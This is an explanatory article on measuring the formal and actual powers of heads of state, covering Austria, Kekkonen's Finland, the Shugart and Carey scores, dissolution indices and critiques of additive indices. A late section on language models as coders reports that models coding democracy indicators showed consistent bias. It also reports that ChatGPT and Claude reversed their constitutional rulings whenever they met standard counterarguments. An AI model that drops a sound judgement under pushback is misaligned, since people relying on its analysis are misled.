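# Measuring the formal and actual power of heads of state

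## Formal and actual power: what is to be measured

The powers of a head of state are what a president or monarch is allowed to do, or can do in practice, in running a country, such as appointing a prime minister, refusing to sign a bill, dissolving parliament, pardoning a prisoner or concluding a treaty. Constitutions list most of these powers, but practice often differs from the list. Some monarchs hold sweeping written powers and exercise almost none of them, while some presidents have controlled areas of policy that their constitution never clearly gave them. Political scientists therefore try to measure written and actual power separately and then compare them. The same problem arises wherever one person signs decisions prepared by someone else or by a computer system.

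### Types of executive

A head of state represents the state, while a head of government directs the government's daily work. In most parliamentary countries these are different people. The head of state then typically performs ceremonies and provides civic leadership, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that advises on constitutions. Its *Non-Executive Presidents in Parliamentary Democracies* explains that this kind of head of state makes no policy but may keep some discretion for extraordinary situations. That discretion is one of the harder things to score.

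In a presidential system, one person is both head of state and head of government, wins office by popular election and serves a fixed term. The legislature cannot remove a president merely because it has lost confidence in them. In a parliamentary system, the head of government comes from the legislature and stays in office only as long as the legislature allows. Anckar (2022) points out in *Presidents, Monarchs, and Prime Ministers* that South Africa and Botswana are unusual because the president is head of both state and government, yet parliament can vote the president out. A semi-presidential system has both a popularly elected president and a prime minister who answers to parliament. OpenStax's textbook chapter *Democracies Parliamentary, Presidential and Semi-Presidential Regimes* classifies about 39 percent of democracies as semi-presidential, 36 percent as parliamentary and 25 percent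 as presidential.

Those percentages depend on a definition that scholars have disputed. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger, who introduced the term, required in 1980 that the president possess "quite considerable powers". Nobody could say how much power that was, or whether to look for it in the constitution or in practice. Robert Elgie later dropped this requirement and kept only criteria that an observer can check quickly: direct election of the president for a fixed term, and a prime minister and cabinet responsible to the legislature. Scholars now agree much more easily on which countries are semi-presidential, but, as Anckar notes, the definition includes countries whose popularly elected president has purely ceremonial duties and excludes those where parliament elects a powerful president. From the late 1930s to the late 1980s, Ireland's president had fewer constitutional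 powers than any other directly elected president.

To measure power, it is safer to leave it out of the classification and score it afterwards. Anckar does this with the wider category of the dual executive, which includes every democracy where the head of state and the head of government are different people. The category ranges from Sweden, where the monarch's role is wholly ceremonial, to Sri Lanka and Peru, where the prime minister is clearly subordinate to the president.

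### Advice, countersignature and convention

Constitutions usually attach conditions to a head of state's powers. Ministerial advice means that the head of state acts on a recommendation from the government. Countersignature means that a minister must also sign an act before it is valid. A head of state bound by both rules can neither initiate an act nor complete it alone, but can still refuse to act. In the Netherlands, for example, parliament is dissolved by royal decree, but *The Role of Monarchy in Modern Democracy* records that the decree needs a minister's countersignature.

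In Constitute Project's English text of the Austrian constitution, *Austria 1920 (reinst. 1945, rev. 2013)*, article 65 lets the president appoint federal officials, conclude treaties and pardon convicts. Article 67 requires a government recommendation and a countersignature for all the president's official acts, unless the constitution provides otherwise. Scoring article 65 without article 67 will therefore greatly overstate the president's formal power.

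Conventions are harder to find because they are unwritten. A convention is a rule that political actors treat as binding even though courts may be unable to enforce it, such as the rule that a monarch signs every bill. In Denmark, a convention called the *dronningerunde*, or queen's round, shapes how a government comes into office. A coder who read only the constitution would miss it. This is a particular problem with monarchs, whose written powers are often far greater than the powers they use.

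### Having a power, using it, changing the outcome

Formal, or *de jure*, power is what the constitution, the law or other written rules allow the holder of an office to do. Actual, or *de facto*, power is what the holder could successfully do in practice, whether or not anyone has tried. Influence is how much the holder changes the outcome from what would have happened otherwise. The gap between the scores for formal and actual power is meaningful only if both scores cover the same powers.

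Austria shows why the use of a power is a poor substitute for any of these. Under Article 70, an exception to the rules just described, the president can dismiss the chancellor or the whole government without a recommendation or countersignature. Appointing a new chancellor requires a countersignature, but the new chancellor provides it. The president can also dissolve parliament if the government proposes it, and so could on paper dismiss one government, appoint another and have the new one propose dissolution.

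The Austrian president's power is narrower in practice than on paper. The Austrian Parliament's *The Federal President* gives two reasons: the chancellor depends on a parliamentary majority, and in most matters the president can act only on what the government proposes. *Das Dilemma des Bundespräsidenten*, by the commentator Filzmaier, illustrates the first reason with the example of a president who lawfully names ordinary citizens as ministers, whom parliament could then vote out. The formal power to choose a chancellor is therefore almost unlimited, but the actual power is roughly the power to choose among people a majority will tolerate. That power can still be considerable when no majority has formed.

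According to the Austrian Parliament, a president has only once rejected ministers whom a chancellor proposed. In 2000 Thomas Klestil refused to appoint Hilmar Kabas as defence minister and Thomas Prinzhorn as infrastructure minister. Klestil held a power, used it and kept both men out of those posts. A president who signs an appointment that the government wanted anyway also visibly uses a real power, but has no influence on the outcome. A president can also have influence without using the power, because a chancellor who expects a refusal may never propose the candidate, which leaves nothing in the record.

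A formal power that has gone unused can still be used later. Norbert Hofer ran for the Austrian presidency in 2016 on the premise that he would use the office's powers actively, and he drew substantial support. In October 2026, his party, the FPÖ, appealed to President Alexander Van der Bellen to intervene because, in its view, the three-party government had failed. An opposition party's appeal is weak evidence of whether an intervention would work, but it shows that politicians still think the president could act. A measure that records only past use would score that possibility as zero.

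### The office and the person: Kekkonen's Finland

Urho Kekkonen was president of Finland from 1956 to 1981 and dominated its politics for most of that time, under a constitution from 1919. The winners of a civil war had largely dictated it, and they wanted a strong president to guard against radicalism. Jyränki (2007), in *Presidential Elements in Government*, describes the president's powers under this constitution. The president heard the ministers before deciding, but their opinions did not bind him, even when they were unanimous. He could dissolve parliament early, for any reason, even if both the majority and the government objected. The government could refuse to carry out his decisions only if they were illegal.

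Yet presidents under this same constitution differed greatly in actual power. Jyränki writes that between the world wars their position varied with the political situation and with who held the office, and that in 1937 Finland seemed to be moving towards ordinary parliamentary government. The war ended that movement. Afterwards the Soviet Union strongly influenced which foreign policies Finland could pursue, and personal contacts with Soviet leaders became a source of power at home. Kekkonen's predecessor, J. K. Paasikivi, concentrated on foreign affairs and left domestic policy to the government. Kekkonen went further. From his second term, which began in 1962, he dictated the most important foreign policy decisions and sometimes presented government and parliament with a *fait accompli*. Meanwhile, the notion of "foreign affairs" widened until it could justify presidential interference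 in politics generally.

Kekkonen sometimes used powers written in the constitution. In April 1961, according to the history site suomenpresidentit.fi, he was planning to dissolve parliament to undermine the alliance behind Olavi Honka, a rival for the presidency. Other actions had no basis in the text. Legal scholars had long defended a presidential right to dismiss ministers without a vote of no confidence, though the constitution contained no such right. In 1971 and 1972 two governments resigned, apparently because Kekkonen had let them know that they had lost his confidence. An all-party commission that began work in 1970 proposed, among other limits, that the president should need another institution's consent to dissolve parliament. Kekkonen voiced his irritation in a press interview, something no index of formal powers has an item for, and the project stalled. Jyränki reports that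 historians almost unanimously believe the interview ended it.

Anckar, whose father described the 1919 constitution as a "smorgasbord" of prerogatives, thinks that it largely explains Kekkonen's rise. Jyränki puts more weight on practice, arguing that the constitution stayed the same in the 1960s while the state organs changed their conduct and in some respects ignored even the letter of the law. The two accounts are largely compatible. The permissive constitution made a dominant president possible, but earlier presidents had been much less dominant under the same text, so it cannot by itself explain why dominance came when it did.

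Comparing successive holders under the same rules is also the practical way to separate the power of an office from the power of a person. Power that stays the same from one holder to the next belongs to the office, while differences come from the person or the circumstances. Person and circumstances are hard to separate in Finland, because one man held the post for a quarter of a century during the Cold War. His prestige, which in Jyränki's judgment sometimes exceeded the institutional framework of his office, was partly a product of that situation. In 1978 nine parties backed his candidacy and he won 81.7 percent of the popular vote.

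Finland later cut its president's formal powers. From 1991 the president could dissolve parliament only on the prime minister's initiative, and the constitution of 2000 gave parliament the choice of prime minister. According to *Finland Forming and Managing Ideologically Heterogeneous Oversized Coalitions*, Duverger had ranked Finland in the earlier period first in Western Europe for the formal powers of its head of state and second, after France, for their actual exercise. Two high rankings can hide a gap between formal and actual power, because a president can leave some written powers unused and exercise unwritten ones, and the two cancel out in a total. The gap therefore has to be worked out separately for each power.

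### Why someone with the right to decide may follow a subordinate

Parliaments and conventions restrain a head of state from outside. Even without such restraints, a head of state can lose control of a decision to advisers who know more. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a theory on this kind of imbalance in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. They were thinking mainly of firms, but they remark that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

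Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects and recommends one. To begin with, all the projects look alike to both. The principal spends effort on finding out what they are worth and succeeds with probability *E*. The agent does the same and succeeds with probability *e*. The principal's favourite project would bring her a profit *B*. The agent's favourite would bring her, on average, only α*B*, where α lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how far their interests agree. With *g*(*E*) as the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

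*E* · *B* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · α*B* − *g*(*E*)

The first term covers the cases in which she is informed and picks what she likes best, whatever the agent recommends. The second covers the cases in which only the agent is informed. Picking blindly is then a bad idea, because at least one project would do serious harm, and doing nothing brings zero. Accepting the agent's recommendation brings α*B* on average, which is more than zero, so she rationally accepts it. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. The agent has the real authority in these cases, even though she could overrule the agent at any moment.

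The principal tries to inform herself up to the point where (1 − α*e*)*B* equals the marginal cost of her effort. The left side shrinks as α or *e* grows, so she checks less when she trusts the agent more or when the agent works harder. She also checks less when she has many subordinates, because each gets less of her attention, and when delay would be harmful, because she looks only briefly before signing. Checking less may leave her better off despite the loss of control, because an agent who expects less interference works harder at finding good projects.

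The model also shows that a simple count of overrulings can be misleading. In its simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the chance that both parties prefer the same one. The principal overrules a recommendation when she is informed and disagrees, which happens with probability *E*(1 − α). Suppose, with invented numbers, that one principal is informed 20 percent of the time and shares the agent's preference 60 percent of the time. She overrules 8 percent of recommendations. Another principal, who is informed 90 percent of the time and shares the preference 95 percent of the time, overrules only 4.5 percent, although she is in control far more often.

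Aghion and Tirole also note that a superior may know enough to overrule her subordinates but choose not to, saving her interventions for important matters so that they keep showing initiative. This forbearance differs from rubber-stamping, even though the signature on the page looks the same. Subordinates also censor themselves by not proposing what they expect to be rejected, so any count of overrulings needs to be corrected for proposals that were never made. Aghion and Tirole suggest other evidence as well, such as questionnaires, who benefits from the decisions, and who in the organisation gets courted.

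The theory fits heads of state only in part. In the theory, the principal can replace the agent's project with her own, but an Austrian president who may act only on a recommendation can only accept or decline it. Ignorance also does not explain why that president leaves the government in office. In Finland, the president may even have been better informed than the government, since a president with personal access to the Soviet leadership knew things that his ministers did not. Low actual power can therefore result from a lack of information, from other institutions or from convention, and the cause cannot be identified from a score alone.

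### Four terms of measurement

An indicator is one scored item in an index, such as the power to veto bills. An aggregation rule combines the indicators into a single score. Anckar, for example, takes seven questions from V-Dem, a yearly dataset in which country experts answer questions about practice. Three concern the appointment and dismissal of ministers; the others cover proposing bills, vetoing them, dissolving the legislature and deciding domestic policy. Anckar converts each answer to a number between 0 and 1 and adds the numbers, which gives every head of state a score from 0 to 7. Simple addition gives the right to propose a bill the same weight as the right to dissolve parliament.

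Validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent scoring gives the same result. An index can have one without the other. Two careful readers of article 70 of the Austrian constitution would both record that the president can dismiss the government alone, so the score would be reliable. It would also be a valid measure of the president's formal power, but not of what the president could do in practice in normal circumstances.

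## Scoring the powers written in a constitution

The type of system is a poor guide to a head of state's formal power, so scoring that power requires reading each constitution. *Beyond Presidentialism and Parliamentarism* (Cheibub, Elkins and Ginsburg 2013) compared 401 constitutions and found that where and when a constitution was written predicts the powers of the executive and legislature better than whether the system is presidential, parliamentary or semi-presidential.

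### From text to score

Scoring begins with a list of powers, and no theory dictates what belongs on it. In *Which Constitutional Provisions Are Most Important?* (2024), Albert, Barak-Corren and colleagues, twelve constitutional scholars in all, rated 340 kinds of provision by how much they matter for how a country's government works. They rated executive decree powers and vetoes as particularly important. They concede that they have similar backgrounds and could all be wrong, so their ratings can help justify a list but not prove it right.

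Each power then needs a scale whose points describe things a reader can find in the text. "Parliament needs two-thirds to override the veto" is a better scale point than "strong veto", because two coders will draw the line for "strong" in different places. The scales should be fixed before anyone starts reading. Coders then have to read the whole constitution as it stood on a chosen date, because a general clause far from the list of powers can change all of them, as article 67 does in Austria.

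The Comparative Constitutions Project, which catalogues the contents of national constitutions, has worked out the remaining steps in detail. The project's *Cataloging the Contents of Constitutions* describes a questionnaire of more than 650 questions. Coders must cite the article that supports each answer. Two coders work through each constitution independently, and then a senior researcher, the "reconciler", checks their answers for errors and settles disagreements. Coders post difficult questions to a message board, where the rulings remain searchable so that similar clauses are treated the same way, even years apart.

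Agreement between two coders is easy to overrate when most of the answers are zeros. Suppose each coder enters 0 for 90 percent of the items and 1 for the rest, at random. They will agree on 82 percent of the items by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible beyond chance. If the two coders agree on 91 percent of the items, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

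### Shugart and Carey's ten powers

The classic scheme comes from Shugart and Carey's *Presidents and Assemblies* (1992). They compared presidents' constitutional powers to find out whether some ways of designing an elected presidency put democracy at more risk than others. They scored each of six powers over legislation and four other powers, mostly concerning the cabinet, from 0 to 4.

| Power | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
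|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto on whole bills | No override possible | Override needs more than two-thirds | Override needs two-thirds | Override needs an absolute majority, or a larger one below two-thirds | No veto, or a simple majority overrides |
| Veto on parts of bills | No override possible | Override needs an extraordinary majority, such as two-thirds | Override needs an absolute majority | A simple majority overrides | No partial veto |
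| Decrees with the force of law | President's own power; assembly cannot effectively rescind | – | Temporary power, few restrictions | Limited power | None, or only what the assembly delegates |
| Sole right to introduce certain bills | Assembly may not amend | – | Assembly may amend within limits | Assembly may amend freely | No such right |
| Budget | Assembly may not amend the president's budget | Assembly may cut items but not raise them | President sets a ceiling; assembly moves money within it | Assembly may add spending only by naming new revenue | Assembly may write or amend the budget freely |
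| Proposing referendums | Unrestricted | – | Restricted | – | None |
| Forming the cabinet | President names ministers alone | Assembly must confirm them | – | President names a premier, subject to investiture, who names the rest | President can name ministers only on the assembly's recommendation |
| Dismissing the cabinet | At will | – | Restricted | Only if the assembly accepts a replacement | No power to dismiss |
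| Assembly's power of censure | None | Restricted, for example by a grace period for new ministers | President may respond by dissolving the assembly | Assembly must name a replacement | Unrestricted |
| Dissolving the assembly | Unrestricted | Limits on frequency or timing | President must also face re-election | Only after the assembly censures a cabinet | None |

A simple majority is more than half of the members who vote, and an absolute majority is more than half of the whole membership. Investiture is a vote in which parliament accepts a new government. Censure is a vote that removes a government or a minister. Because this power belongs to parliament, the president gets more points the more limited it is.

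Some of the scale points rest on an argument about how legislatures behave. If a simple majority can override a veto on a whole bill, the veto scores 0, because the majority that passed the bill can pass it again. A veto on part of a bill scores 1 under the same rule, because members often vote for a clause they dislike in return for support on another. If the president vetoes the clause they dislike and signs the rest into law, they have no reason to vote for that clause again, so the override may fail.

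Shugart and Carey added up the scores for the two groups of powers separately, but noted that giving some powers more weight might be justified. Six of the ten breakdowns of democracy in their sample happened under presidents with great powers of both kinds. They warned that the sample was too small to claim statistical significance.

### Austria, article by article

In the published scores, Austria's president gets 0 on all six legislative powers and 5 out of 16 on the four non-legislative powers: 1 for forming the cabinet, 0 for dismissing it, 0 for censure and 4 for dissolving the assembly. The country table doesn't cite the constitutional articles behind the scores, so checking them means coding the constitution again.

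Five of the legislative zeros are easy to confirm. Under article 47, the president certifies by signature that a law was passed in accordance with the constitution. This is not a veto in Shugart and Carey's sense, because the president cannot reject a law as bad policy. There is no partial veto either. Article 41 lists who may introduce bills, and the president is not among them. The government drafts the budget under article 51, and parliament decides under article 43 whether a bill goes to a referendum.

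The zero for decrees is more doubtful. Article 18 allows the president to issue provisional decrees that change the law when the National Council, the lower house, cannot meet in time to prevent serious harm. The government must propose the decree, a parliamentary subcommittee must consent, and the National Council can later demand its repeal. These limits are severe, but the power comes from the constitution and is not delegated by parliament. By the wording of the scale, a limited decree power scores 1.

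For cabinet formation, article 70 has the president appoint the chancellor and, "on his recommendation", the other ministers. The closest score is 1, because the chancellor chooses the rest of the cabinet, although the definition of that score also mentions an investiture vote, which an Austrian chancellor does not need to take office. The president scores 0 on censure because article 74 lets the National Council remove the government or a minister by an "explicit vote of no confidence".

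The published score of 0 for dismissal is the hardest to defend. The president can dismiss the chancellor or the whole government acting alone, which should earn at least a 2, the score for a restricted power. It arguably deserves a 4, since article 70 requires the chancellor's recommendation only for dismissing a single minister. The 0 may come from an error in the scheme itself. In Shugart and Carey's printed scale, a president scores 0 for dismissal if the assembly may censure and remove ministers, which is a criterion for censure. Their explanation in the text instead gives 0 to a president who cannot dismiss anyone. They did not apply the printed wording consistently, since they gave Germany's Weimar Republic 0 for censure but 4 for dismissal.

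The 4 for dissolution looks too high. Article 29 lets the president dissolve the National Council "only once for the same reason", and under the scheme's rule a limit on frequency lowers the score to 3. Article 67 matters more, because it lets the president dissolve the council only when the government proposes it. The scale has no score for this, so a coder will stay at 3 if they count the power to agree to a dissolution, or enter 0 if they count only what the president can do alone.

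If cabinet formation stays at 1, the four non-legislative scores can add up to between 3 and 8, depending on how the coder settles these questions. The published total of 5 falls within that range, but partly because a low score for dismissal offsets a high one for dissolution. It is also one point higher than the French president's total for the same four powers. That ranking is defensible for a measure of written powers, because the French constitution gives the president no right to dismiss the government. But it would be a serious mistake to treat the total as a measure of actual power.

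### Wordings that force a choice

Shugart and Carey's scores are inconsistent across items when a president can act only on someone else's proposal. A president who can name ministers only on the assembly's recommendation, as in Ireland, gets 0, while Austria's president gets full marks for the power to dissolve the assembly, even though the government must propose the dissolution. A coder can avoid this inconsistency by recording separately who may begin an act and who may refuse it, then converting both answers into a score.

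How hard a veto is to override depends partly on whether the required majority is a share of all members or only of those present. In a chamber of 100 members with 60 present, an absolute majority of the membership is 51 votes, while two-thirds of those present is only 40. Shugart and Carey give a veto more points if overriding it takes two-thirds than if it takes an absolute majority, which is right when nearly all members attend but wrong in this example. Rules can also differ by type of bill. In Costa Rica the president has no veto over the budget (0) but has a veto on other bills that takes two-thirds to override (2), and the scheme records the average, 1. Nicaragua also gets 1, because an absolute majority there can override any veto.

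Sometimes the text does not make clear who holds a power. *Presidential Legislative Powers* (Bulmer, 2017) gives examples for the right to introduce bills, which belongs to "the national government" in Colombia, to the "executive power" in Costa Rica, and to the presidency acting through its ministers in Uruguay. In a presidential system, it matters little whether a coder credits the president or the government, because the president leads the government. Under a dual executive, the same phrase may well mean the prime minister, in which case crediting the president would inflate the president's score.

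Decree powers are hard to score because the word "decree" has two meanings. Nearly every executive issues regulations to carry out existing laws, and many languages call these decrees. Shugart and Carey count only decrees that make new law. They suspect that scholars have exaggerated the powers of Latin American presidents because the Spanish word *decreto* covers both kinds. Even when a decree does make new law, one article of the constitution can change the effect of another. Before 1991, a Colombian president needed the cabinet's unanimous agreement to use emergency powers. Because the president alone hired and fired the cabinet, Shugart and Carey considered this hardly a restraint and scored the power 2.

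Brazil shows why the date of the text matters. Shugart and Carey scored its president's decree power 4 because, as they described the 1988 constitution, an urgent measure stayed in force unless Congress voted to rescind it, and the president could then declare it again. Bulmer writes that these measures lapse after 60 days unless Congress turns them into law, a rule that would make a 4 hard to justify. Bulmer also reports that Brazil's presidents have routinely used this power for non-urgent matters, although the text limits it to urgent ones. A coder of formal power should record the limit and leave the routine breaches to a measure of practice.

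Some rules fall outside the scale. Bulmer notes that in Chile the president's budget takes effect automatically if Congress has not passed one within 60 days. That puts pressure on Congress, but Shugart and Carey's budget scale measures only how far the assembly may amend the budget. A codebook needs a way to record such cases, and the Comparative Constitutions Project's answer of "other", followed by an explanation, is better than forcing them into the closest category.

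### Longer, shorter and finer lists

In the 1990s Joel Hellman and Timothy Frye used a much longer list of 27 powers, designed for the new presidencies of post-communist countries. It includes many appointments that Shugart and Carey leave out, such as those to the courts, the central bank and the military command. Its scale is cruder, with one point for a power the president holds alone and half a point for a shared power. This list suits countries where controlling the state apparatus matters as much as controlling legislation. It would give Austria's president credit for appointing officials, but it leaves unclear whether appointing on a recommendation counts as sharing a power or merely signing.

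Lee Metcalf's 2000 revision stayed closer to Shugart and Carey's scheme. It kept the scores from 0 to 4, added an item for the president's right to send laws to a constitutional court, and redrew several scales to suit semi-presidential systems, where presidents often share a power with the prime minister or cabinet. Alan Siaroff's 2003 index takes account of practice as well as the constitutional text.

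The finest scale covers a single power. Goplerud and Schleiter, in *An Index of Assembly Dissolution Powers*, score everyone who takes part in dissolving a parliament, including the prime minister, the government, the legislature and the president. Their scale runs from 0, for no constitutional power, to 10, for one person who can dissolve parliament at will. The score starts at 10 and shrinks with every constraint:

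score = 10 × *role* × *trigger* × *collective* × *barriers* × *conditionality*

Each factor is 1 if there is no constraint of that kind.

- *Role* and *trigger* concern the steps of the process. An actor who can take the final decision only after someone else has freely started the process gets 0.5. One who can act only after a political crisis, such as repeated failure to form a government, gets 0.25.
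- *Collective* reflects the difficulty of agreeing within a group. It is 0.85 for a government and 0.70 for a legislature deciding by simple majority.
- *Barriers* takes off 0.1 for each year in which the constitution forbids dissolution.
- *Conditionality* halves the score for each other actor whose consent is necessary, and takes off 5 percent for each one whom the actor must merely consult.

In Germany, for example, a chancellor who wants an early election can call a confidence vote, but parliament must then defeat the government and the president must agree to the dissolution. Each required consent halves the score, so the chancellor gets 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The president can decide only after the chancellor has started the process, which halves the score once, so the president gets 10 × 0.5 = 5.

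The same rules fill the gap in Austria's coding. The president can dissolve the National Council only after the government proposes it, which scores 10 × 0.5 = 5. The government needs the president's consent and its members must agree, so it scores 10 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 4.25. The National Council can also dissolve itself by passing an ordinary law, which scores 10 × 0.70 = 7. On this index, the president therefore has less power over dissolution than parliament has, whereas Shugart and Carey's 4 out of 4 suggests that the president has full control.

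The weights are judgements, since nothing in a constitution shows that a power should count for exactly half when its holder needs consent. Goplerud and Schleiter also depart from the text for monarchs. They assign a monarch's powers to the government or prime minister because they think no monarch in their sample may dissolve parliament on his or her own initiative. They publish a record of each reassignment so that others can reverse it.

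*How Powerful is the U.S. President?* (Elkins 2021) uses data from the Comparative Constitutions Project to count how many of seven powers a constitution gives the national executive: initiating laws, issuing decrees, proposing constitutional amendments, declaring emergencies, vetoing bills, challenging the constitutionality of laws and dissolving the legislature. By this count, the American president is weak compared with other presidents, and the lawmaking power of executives has on average doubled since 1900. A country scores a point for each power whether the president, the prime minister or the government as a whole holds it. Austria, for example, scores a point for initiating laws because its government can do so, although its president cannot. The count is therefore useful for comparing executives with legislatures, but it does not measure the power of heads of state. To measure that,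 a researcher has to go back to the underlying data and count only the powers that the text gives to the head of state.

### Language models as coders

Reading every constitution twice takes a great deal of time, but a language model can read one in minutes. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *New Topic Integration Tool Solves Core Research Challenge* (2025) describes software that partly automates the search for passages on a given topic, combining automated text analysis with expert judgement. The passages must still be scored, and the most relevant evidence on scoring comes from other kinds of political coding.

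In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026), models summarised party manifestos on six policy dimensions and placed each party on a scale. Their scores typically correlated with expert surveys at 0.87 to 0.92. This is encouraging, but coding a constitution requires more than a high correlation. A model that placed every party one point to the right of where the experts did would correlate perfectly with them but never match their scores. The share of exact matches matters more on a scale where 2 means a two-thirds override and 3 means a harder one.

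*Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) reports systematic errors of this kind. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both now old, coded indicators from V-Dem. The models largely matched the experts for many countries, but where they differed, one was consistently too pessimistic about democracy and the other too generous. Judging how democratic a country is leaves more room for attitude than reading a veto clause does, so the bias may be smaller for constitutions. Finding out requires testing models on constitutions that people have already coded.

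Another risk is that a model's legal interpretation can depend on how it is prompted. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) asked ChatGPT and Claude to decide constitutional cases and found that the outcome depended on which theory of interpretation they told the models to apply. Both models also reversed themselves in every case when faced with standard counterarguments. If a coder argues with a model until it gives the expected score, that score therefore does not independently confirm the coder's judgment. The instructions should be the same for every country and include the full scale. Earlier work by Halterman and Keith, described in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), showed that giving a model the codebook text instead of just the name of a concept materially changed the validity of its coding.

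Models may be most useful for finding the clauses that need a human. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between human experts was 93 percent on texts where several models agreed and 60 percent on texts where the models disagreed. If the same pattern holds for constitutions, a researcher could run several models on every clause and send the disputed ones to specialists. Austria's dissolution power should be among them. Agreement between models would not prove a score correct, because the models may share a misreading or repeat published scores from their training data.

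*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) offers a workable way to divide the coding between a model and researchers, although it covers a different body of law. Claude Opus located provisions and proposed codes, and researchers checked each provision before its code entered the dataset. Each record that the model helped to code carries a confidence flag, and two researchers had to validate the low-confidence records. The dataset keeps the original wording of each provision beside the English so that anyone can trace a score to its source. The codebook went through fourteen major versions as difficult cases came up.

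## Combining separate powers into one score

Most studies that use scores of presidential power need one number per country to compare with another, such as election turnout. Doyle and Elgie (2014), in *Maximizing the Reliability of Cross-National Measures of Presidential Power*, searched leading political science journals up to the end of 2011 and found 49 studies with presidential power in a statistical model. In 45 of them, presidential power was a possible cause of something else, and 30 of those 45 found a significant effect. Eleven of the 49 dealt with a specific kind of power. A study of budget balances, for example, used only the president's budget and veto powers. The other 38 dealt with presidential power in general, and most did not define it further.

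### What adding up assumes

Nearly every index adds up its item scores. Doyle and Elgie, for example, add up the scores on Shugart and Carey's ten items, which gives each president a total between 0 and 40.

A plain sum, like Anckar's, gives all items the same weight. The choice of items adds a less visible weighting, because areas of power with more items count for more. Six of its ten items concern legislation, which therefore accounts for 24 of the 40 possible points. Splitting the cabinet items more finely would have given cabinet powers more weight. Addition also treats every step on a scale as equally large, although the step from no veto to a weak one may matter more than the step from a strong veto to an absolute one.

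A sum also lets one power make up for the lack of another. For example, a hypothetical president who can issue lasting decrees (4), has a veto that takes two-thirds to override (2) and sets a ceiling on the budget (2) would have a total of 8 if all other powers scored 0. So would a president who can only name ministers alone (4) and dismiss the cabinet at will (4). The first can make law but cannot choose the ministers, while the second controls the cabinet but cannot block a bill, so a study of how presidents affect legislation using these totals would treat them as identical.

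Fortin (2012), in *Measuring presidential powers*, objected to additive indices partly because using a total in a causal analysis implies that countries with equal totals are equivalent, although very different sets of powers can produce the same total. On Shugart and Carey's ten items, well over 100,000 combinations of scores add up to 17, which is Panama's total.

### Testing whether the items belong together

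Adding up the items would be easier to defend if they all reflected one underlying quantity. Analysts can look for such a quantity with factor analysis, which tests whether a few unobserved factors could account for the correlations between items. For example, if pupils who do well in algebra also do well in geometry, but their French marks follow a different pattern, one ability probably lies behind both mathematics marks and another behind the French marks. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variation it accounts for, with each item contributing one unit. Analysts commonly keep only factors with an eigenvalue above 1, because a weaker factor accounts for less variation than a single item contributes.

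Fortin applied this method to Shugart and Carey's scores, pooled with scores that Frye, Hellman and Tucker had collected for post-communist countries. Doyle and Elgie report that seven of the ten items formed one factor. Fortin found no separate dimensions for legislative and non-legislative powers, so the data did not support Shugart and Carey's division into those two groups. The data also did not support adding up all ten items, because three of them did not fit the factor. Fortin concluded that existing indices have "limited validity".

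This is strong evidence against treating the total as a measurement of one hidden quantity, but weaker evidence against adding the powers together. Factor analysis detects which powers constitutions tend to grant together, and a power can matter without usually accompanying the others. Wages and dividends both count towards a person's income, even if people with high wages do not usually receive high dividends. A researcher who regards presidential power as the sum of its parts can add them even if they are uncorrelated, but needs a reason for the weights, which cannot be derived from the data.

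Fortin also doubted that additive indices can tell presidential, semi-presidential and parliamentary systems apart. That would be a serious fault in an index meant to classify systems, but less of one in a measure of formal power, because the type of system is a poor guide to that power.

The number of dimensions may depend on the institution and on the items. Sieberer used factor analysis on the powers of 15 Western European parliaments and argues that parliamentary power has three distinct parts: influencing policy directly, selecting office-holders and controlling the cabinet afterwards. A parliament can be strong in one and weak in another, which a single total would hide.

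### Scoring combinations

Some powers are stronger in combination. Suppose that a president's decrees stay in force until parliament repeals them by law. If the president has no veto, a simple majority can repeal any decree. But a president whose veto takes two-thirds to override can block the repeal as long as slightly more than a third of the members support the decree. An additive index includes points for the decree power and the veto, but none for their combined effect.

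Morgenstern, Perez and Peterson argue in *Revisiting Shugart and Carey's Relation of Executive Powers and Democratic Breakdown* that additive measures have led to misleading conclusions for this reason, and propose scoring combinations of powers instead. They repeated Shugart and Carey's analysis, added what had happened in the same countries since 1992, and used their new method to test the claim that weak presidencies help democracies last longer. They found little support for it. Since the new test also covers more years, the change in scoring may not fully explain the different result. Shugart and Carey took such criticism well, calling their early work "rough and imprecise in places" in their preface to the journal issue introduced by *President and Assemblies. 25 years after Shugart and Carey's book*.

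Combinations of powers are hard to study because there are so many. Ten powers that a president either has or lacks can combine in 1,024 ways, but Doyle and Elgie's whole collection covers only 181 constitutional periods in 116 countries, so most combinations would have no example. A researcher therefore has to pick a few powers and argue in advance which combinations should matter. This takes more judgement than adding up the powers, but readers can examine the argument, whereas few notice that a sum gives every power equal weight.

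A milder remedy is to multiply scores instead of adding them, as Goplerud and Schleiter do within their index of dissolution powers. This suits steps in a single process, where a block at one step weakens everything that follows. It works poorly for separate powers, because a president who could rule by decree but had no veto would score 0 overall.

The usefulness of a power also depends on what other politicians want, so no rule for combining powers can give it a fixed value. A veto makes no difference when the president and the legislative majority agree. In a computer model of presidents and legislatures, Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga found that decree authority was a key factor in policy stability, but that the effect of most institutional variables depended on the players' positions. These positions can change at every election without any change to the constitution.

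### Asking experts for the weights

Research on parliaments offers a model for choosing weights openly. In 2009 Steven Fish and Matthew Kroenig published the Parliamentary Powers Index, which counts how many of 32 powers each of 158 national legislatures has and gives every power equal weight. Chernykh, Doyle and Power (2017), in *Measuring Legislative Power*, asked 296 political scientists how important each power was and used the answers to weight the powers. They published the weights, so other researchers can also use them to build partial indices.

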